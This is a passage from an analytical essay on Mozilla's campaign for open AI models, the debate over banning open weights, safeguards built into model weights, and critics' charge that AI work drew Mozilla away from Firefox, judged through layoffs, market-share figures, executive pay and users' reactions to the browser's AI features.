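Krikorian's remaining argument is about money. By Mozilla's figures, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the revenue. He says the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time models became cheap, and that this shows where the incentives lie, though not that there is a conspiracy. The timing is doubtful, since Krikorian himself dates Amodei's warning to 2023. Supporters of open models can have financial incentives too. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. A motive also doesn't show that a warning is false, which was a problem with Mozilla's similar charge in 2024 as well.

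### Waiting for the first disaster

In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander looked for people campaigning to ban open models and found little sign of them. Alexander, who has long worried about AI risk, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. A few had proposed policies that would rule out some open models, but they treated this as a side effect. He admitted that he might have missed someone, and he did not discuss Mozilla.

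Alexander expects criminals to use open models and doubts that developers can keep publishing the most capable ones, but he opposes spending effort on a ban in advance. He argues that governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly once one has begun, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers that give no early warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. He thinks misuse will give a warning, because hackers will do billions of dollars of damage and governments will then step in. Even in biology, he expects a model to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and most past biological attacks killed nobody.

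Alexander himself raises the best objection to his plan, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the stage when AI enables mild attacks and the stage when it enables catastrophic ones. A model's release also can't be undone. A ban passed after the first serious attack would stop the next model, but the attacker's model would still be on thousands of computers, along with anything better that developers had published in the meantime. Alexander's plan works if the models in circulation by then are not yet capable of something much worse. Open models' lag behind closed ones helps, because it lets governments see what open models will soon be able to do, but only if governments act on that warning.

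Zvi Mowshowitz, who attacked the case for open models in 2023, admits in *AI #179 Part 2* that the level at which they become unsafe "has proven higher than I expected". He still believes there is such a level, and dismissed the July letter as a list of platitudes that its signatories gave up nothing by endorsing. He expects open models to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos within about a year, and thinks that the world will by then either have fixed enough of its software or suffer the consequences. Like Alexander, he expects smaller disasters to come before the worst ones, but he is more pessimistic about the response, which he still fears would involve intrusive surveillance.

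### Safeguards for models that nobody controls

Mozilla's practical proposals came mainly from its second meeting with Columbia University. *A different take on AI safety* (2024), published by Mozilla, describes the research agenda that more than 45 participants agreed on there. They wanted better open-source classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content, including child abuse material. They proposed shared tests, so that a small company could compare classifiers without building its own tests, and a "cookbook" for developers with little safety experience. For AI agents, which take actions as well as write text, they suggested rules for when a person must step in. They also wanted communities affected by AI to help define what counts as harm.

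These proposals are useful to the many developers who want to make their products safe but lack the money or skill. For instance, many classifiers work poorly outside English, and an open one is easier to adapt to other languages. But an attacker would leave these tools out.

A safeguard has to be in the weights to hinder an attacker. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can resist malicious retraining ten times as well as defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. Tse and colleagues point out that it fails if the attacker supplies the missing information when using the model. They are more pessimistic about making a finished model forget dangerous material, because researchers have undone some of the best methods by retraining on as few as ten unrelated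 examples. Developers could at least try such attacks before publishing a model, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as uncommon.

Somebody also has to decide when safeguards are inadequate. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety, with wider access for models that pass stricter tests. Tse and colleagues go further and recommend suspending a release if the model crosses a defined risk threshold. The framework Mozilla promoted in August 2026 deliberately prescribes no correct level of openness, and instead offers developers and regulators a common vocabulary for deciding case by case. That suits a coalition whose members disagree, but it means Mozilla still has not said which model, if any, it would want a developer to keep closed.

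Mozilla's own research also weakens its claim that openness brings transparency. Its September report examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can test and study the weights of these models, but they can't check the training data, for example to see whether the developer removed dangerous biology from it. Baker had hoped the open-source community would come to demand more than the definition requires, but the best-known releases don't yet meet even the definition. In his introduction to the report, Krikorian mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that published its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible if a developer wants it.

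## The charge that AI drew Mozilla away from Firefox

Firefox largely funds Mozilla's campaign for open AI, since most of Mozilla's income comes from Google's payments to be the browser's default search engine. Many long-standing supporters think Mozilla has neglected the browser to pursue AI. They could be right even if Mozilla is right about open models. The complaint still bears on the argument for openness, because Mozilla offers Firefox as its main proof that an open project can improve a whole industry.

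Critics tend to merge three complaints that each need separate evidence. Some object that AI took money and staff from the browser, some that people who chose Firefox for privacy and control don't want AI in it, and some that Baker's pay rose while Firefox declined.

### Money and staff

Mozilla's deepest cuts to its browser staff came before its AI push. The Mozilla Corporation laid off about 70 people in January 2020 and about 250 more in August. Baker blamed the pandemic, although revenue had reached a record the year before. Rouget wrote in *Goodbye Mozilla* that the August cuts included every engineer on Servo, an experimental browser engine (the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what the user sees). This is probably the clearest case of Mozilla giving up long-term work on browsers, and it happened two and a half years before Mozilla had an AI company.

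In Patel's *Erase browser history*, a February 2023 interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, Baker explained why Mozilla was looking beyond its search deal with Google. She agreed that the deal was worth about $450 million, said that perhaps 15% of revenue now came from other sources, and did not know whether Firefox contained "another half-billion-dollar business". She also admitted that Mozilla's products had been weak for about ten years, because it was easy to get wrapped up in the mission and lose sight of what people needed. This admission is more damaging than much of what her critics allege, and it has nothing to do with AI. According to The Verge's *Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker leaves the company’s board* (2025), she suggested in the same interview that AI could reset the browser landscape. If so, AI was a chance for Firefox to win people back.

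Mozilla launched Mozilla.ai the next month with an investment of $30 million. In *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, Surman and Draief (2023) described it as a startup and a community that would build open-source AI tools, beginning with a "trust layer" on top of large language models. They imagined AI that would deal with shops, social networks and governments on a person's behalf and be "owned by each of us". None of this was work on a browser, so the $30 million did go to something other than Firefox.

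But $30 million was less than one month of Google's payments to Mozilla at the rate Baker had just confirmed. Spread over three years, it would have been $10 million a year, or about 2% of what Google was paying annually. Baker told Patel that Mozilla's browser team was a fraction of the size of Chrome's, and an extra $10 million a year would not have changed that. The $30 million excludes whatever Mozilla has since spent adding AI to Firefox itself, which is the larger unknown.

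On 8 February 2024 Baker stepped down as chief executive to work on AI and internet safety as chair of the Foundation. She told Brady that the decision was her own (*Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy*, 2024). In her announcement, which had "focused execution" in its title, she said she would represent Mozilla in public on policy, open source and community, at a time when "everyone battles to own the future of AI". Laura Chambers, a board member, became the Corporation's interim chief executive.

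Five days later the Corporation cut about 60 jobs, roughly 5% of its staff. It said it wanted to put more resources into products such as Firefox for phones and planned to bring AI into the browser. An opinion column in The Register, which the forum user underline960 reposted, tied the layoffs to Mozilla's "open source AI" announcement. It wrongly added that Chambers laid off another third of the staff in November. That cut was at the Foundation, which Chambers did not run and which does not make Firefox. Mozilla gave both Firefox and AI as reasons for the February cut, so the cut isn't evidence that one lost out to the other.

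Other critics object to nearly everything Mozilla does outside the browser. Jamie Zawinski, one of Netscape's early programmers, wrote that Mozilla should build the reference browser, fight for open standards, and do nothing else. *Mozilla (Firefox) leadership bashing*, by the FreeBSD developer cracauer@, quotes this with approval. In The Register in 2025, Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols declared Firefox "dead to me". He complained about the layoffs and the browser's small market share, but also about the closure of Pocket, which saved articles for later, and Fakespot, which used AI to spot fake product reviews. His complaint about the closures conflicts with Zawinski's position, under which Mozilla would never have run either service. According to Slashdot's *Firefox is Fine. The People Running It are Not*, a rebuttal in The Register defended the browser and blamed managers who did not understand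 which parts of it mattered to users. If so, Mozilla's work on AI could be one symptom of a management problem that predates it.

### What the market-share figures can show

StatCounter measures browser share by counting page views on websites that carry its tracking code. By its count, Firefox had 30% of the world's browsing in 2009, according to Search Engine Journal. That share had fallen to 25.23% by November 2011, when The Sociable's *Chrome on track to become world’s dominant browser, overtakes Firefox globally* reported that Chrome had passed it. It averaged 3.36% over the year to May 2021, in figures published by the University of Michigan. Statista gives 2.9% for the summer of 2023, a few months after Mozilla.ai's launch. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives 2.8% for September 2026.

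About 98% of the fall in Firefox's share of browsing since 2009, in percentage points, had happened by May 2021, so AI cannot have started it. Phones explain a good part of the fall, since they come with another company's browser and Firefox accounts for less than 1% of browsing on them.

The recent decline is worse than it looks in percentage points, though. In falling from 3.36% to 2.8%, Firefox lost one sixth of its remaining share. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and tries to exclude bots, puts Firefox higher than StatCounter does but also records a decline. TechnologyChecker reports that Firefox fell from 3.85% of human traffic in the third quarter of 2025 to 3.65% a year later. On desktop, which accounts for nine in ten Firefox sessions, it fell from 8.04% to 7.40%. Mozilla announced its plan for an AI browser in the middle of that period. Some users may well have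 left because of it, but the data don't show why people left.

A much-repeated figure of 3.79% for Firefox's desktop share in May 2026 is probably a measurement error. TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026), citing StatCounter, reported that the share had fallen to that level from 5.88% a year earlier. By September, StatCounter had it at 6.11%. A browser is unlikely to lose a third of its share and regain it all within four months, and Cloudflare's figures for May show a rise.

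Even a perfect measure of market share would not show how much neglect hurt Firefox, because nobody knows how it would have done with more engineers. It might have declined just as fast against browsers that come preinstalled on devices. Delays to browser features are better evidence of neglect. For example, TechSpot notes that users had been asking for proper HDR video, which shows a wider range of brightness, for more than six years before it began to arrive on Windows and Linux in 2026. That wait suggests a shortage of attention, but it began before Mozilla.ai existed.

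### Baker's pay

According to Mozilla's tax filings, Baker received $2.46 million in 2018, more than $3 million in 2020, more than $5.5 million in 2021 and more than $6.9 million in 2022. She received about $6.1 million in 2024, although she was chief executive for less than six weeks of that year. The filings list pay in the year it was received, so the 2024 figure may include bonuses for earlier work.

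The Register's columnist mocked Baker's "six-million-bucks salary". A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted an older version of the charge, in which her pay had risen by 400% between 2008 and 2018 while Firefox's share fell by 85%. The commenter also quoted her defence that she had learned her pay was "about an 80% discount to market", which she thought too much to ask of people and their families. If she was describing her pay for 2018, comparable jobs paid about $12 million, and by 2022 her discount had shrunk to about 44%.

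Baker's defence explains why Mozilla might have to pay well, but not why her pay should have nearly tripled over four years in which Mozilla laid off some 320 people. She told Patel that Mozilla put its mission first, its users second and revenue third. An organisation with those priorities can expect people to ask why it compares its chief executive's pay with pay at companies that put revenue first.

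Baker's pay is, however, a weak explanation for Firefox's decline. In 2022 it was about 1.5% of Google's payments to Mozilla, too little to determine how the browser fared. Her pay also rose most steeply before Mozilla.ai launched, so it isn't evidence that AI drew Mozilla away from Firefox.

### AI in a browser chosen for control

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who had spent a year running Firefox, became the Corporation's chief executive in December 2025 and announced that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser". Baker had already left. She wrote in her farewell post that Mozilla's next era would centre on managing a portfolio of organisations and that her approach would be "quite different".

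The best-argued reply came within days from Alex Kontos, who makes Waterfox, a browser built from Firefox's code. In *No AI Here*, Kontos (2025) sympathised with Mozilla's need for new income and did not object to Firefox's translation tool, which runs on the user's own computer and does one thing. He objected to large language models, which he called "black boxes" that nobody can audit. A browser is supposed to be the user's agent on the web, but he argued that a language model that reorganises the tabs and decides what the user sees becomes another agent between the user and the browser. An off switch doesn't help anyone check what the model does while it is on.

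Baker had also complained of black boxes, but the openness she proposed would not by itself meet Kontos's objection. A day after his post, Kontos restated the objection more carefully, because a translation model is also a neural network whose workings are obscure. He trusts a narrow model whose output a user can compare with its input, not a general one with broad access to a person's browsing. The restated objection is sound, and it applies to open and closed models alike.

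In January 2026, Mozilla explained why it works on AI in *Owners, not renters* (2026), which also starts from the browser as the user's agent but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that AI systems are becoming the new intermediary between people and the internet, and will filter information and negotiate for their users. Unless somebody builds open systems, it argues, people will rent their intelligence from companies that can change the terms at any time. The disagreement is largely about whether most people will soon browse through an AI agent whatever Mozilla does. If they will, Firefox had better offer one they can control. But many people may prefer a browser that just displays pages, and Firefox is one of the few that could have given them that.

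The strategy also partly supports the complaint about priorities. It lists five kinds of work for 2026, including tools for developers, a marketplace for licensed data and investment in startups. Firefox is not among them, and appears only as a success from twenty years ago. Mozilla does have separate plans for the browser. The roadmap it published in June includes tab groups on phones and customisable keyboard shortcuts, which are among the features users request most often.

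### Whether critics accepted the off switch

Mozilla responded to the anger in December by promising an option to disable AI entirely. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) wrote that he had deserved the backlash and that Mozilla had hurried out the controls, partly because he too was tired of seeing AI everywhere. In the months after the controls launched, about 1% of users turned off all the AI features and 3% turned off particular ones, most often those closer to generative AI.

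These numbers make it hard to believe that most Firefox users desperately want to get rid of AI, but they don't show that most users want it. Enzor-DeMeo warns against reading them that way. Few people change default settings. The users who most disliked AI may already have moved to Waterfox, and people who switch off AI are probably more likely to switch off the usage reports that would let Mozilla count them.

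Critics disagreed about the controls. On Hacker News, one commenter thought Mozilla should have shipped the switch from the start but praised the result, because it also covers future features and lets users turn individual features back on. Another thought Mozilla should remove the AI code from the browser and offer it as extensions.

In *Thoughts on the Future of Web Browsers*, Sarah Jamie Lewis (2026) describes her attempt to remove features from Firefox with a patch that deleted more than 850,000 lines across 1,605 files. She thinks the usual practice of disabling these features in settings is not enough, because they are large, increasingly tied into the rest of the browser and, in her view, should be nowhere near its core. Every release also makes them harder for others to remove. She doubts that volunteers have the money or the people to keep removing them, and is prepared to fail.

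JR Conlin, who left Mozilla in June 2026 after more than 15 years as a developer, is closer to accepting the switch. In a post called "Leaving Mozilla", reported by PiunikaWeb (2026), he said he would keep Firefox as his daily browser with the newer experimental features off, but he wanted big changes to be off until users chose them. He called Firefox's users "deeply abnormal", since they go out of their way to install it, and said new leaders keep chasing growth with features people already have in Chrome or Edge, then do more of the same if that fails. He advised Mozilla to "be boring for a while", fix old bugs and rebuild ties with the volunteers, many of whom felt betrayed. PiunikaWeb made the comparison with Mozilla's new AI features. Conlin's complaint was broader, and his examples of projects that Mozilla had pushed away too soon, such as Servo and the email program Thunderbird, are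 older than its AI work.

Mozilla kept adding AI to Firefox. Its main AI feature, Smart Window, is still in beta. It puts an assistant in a panel beside the web page and lets the user choose the model behind it. On 16 September 2026 Mozilla (2026) announced that the choices would include Mistral Small 4, a model from Mistral, whose chief executive had also signed the Joint Statement. Mozilla argues that a few companies could otherwise control the browser, the search engine and the model together, and that Mistral, an independent developer, can now reach people without owning a browser. Smart Window is Mozilla's best answer to the charge of distraction, because it is AI work that also develops Firefox.

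The answer addresses less of Kontos's worry, which was about a general model with access to his browsing. The education writer Stephen Downes tried Smart Window on the day of the announcement. In *Mozilla and Mistral*, Downes (2026) was interested to find that it remembers what he has been reading and tailors its answers accordingly, and he noted that he could always turn it off. When he asked it who had written the page he was looking at, it answered wrongly.

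Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is still trying to attract the general public, which Conlin and Kontos think Mozilla should stop chasing. In a November interview with BDM, *« Nous devons donner aux internautes une raison de redécouvrir Firefox »* (2026), he said Mozilla had to give people a reason to rediscover the browser. Mozilla had unveiled its most ambitious redesign since 2021 at the end of September, too late for the third-quarter traffic figures to show whether people were rediscovering Firefox.
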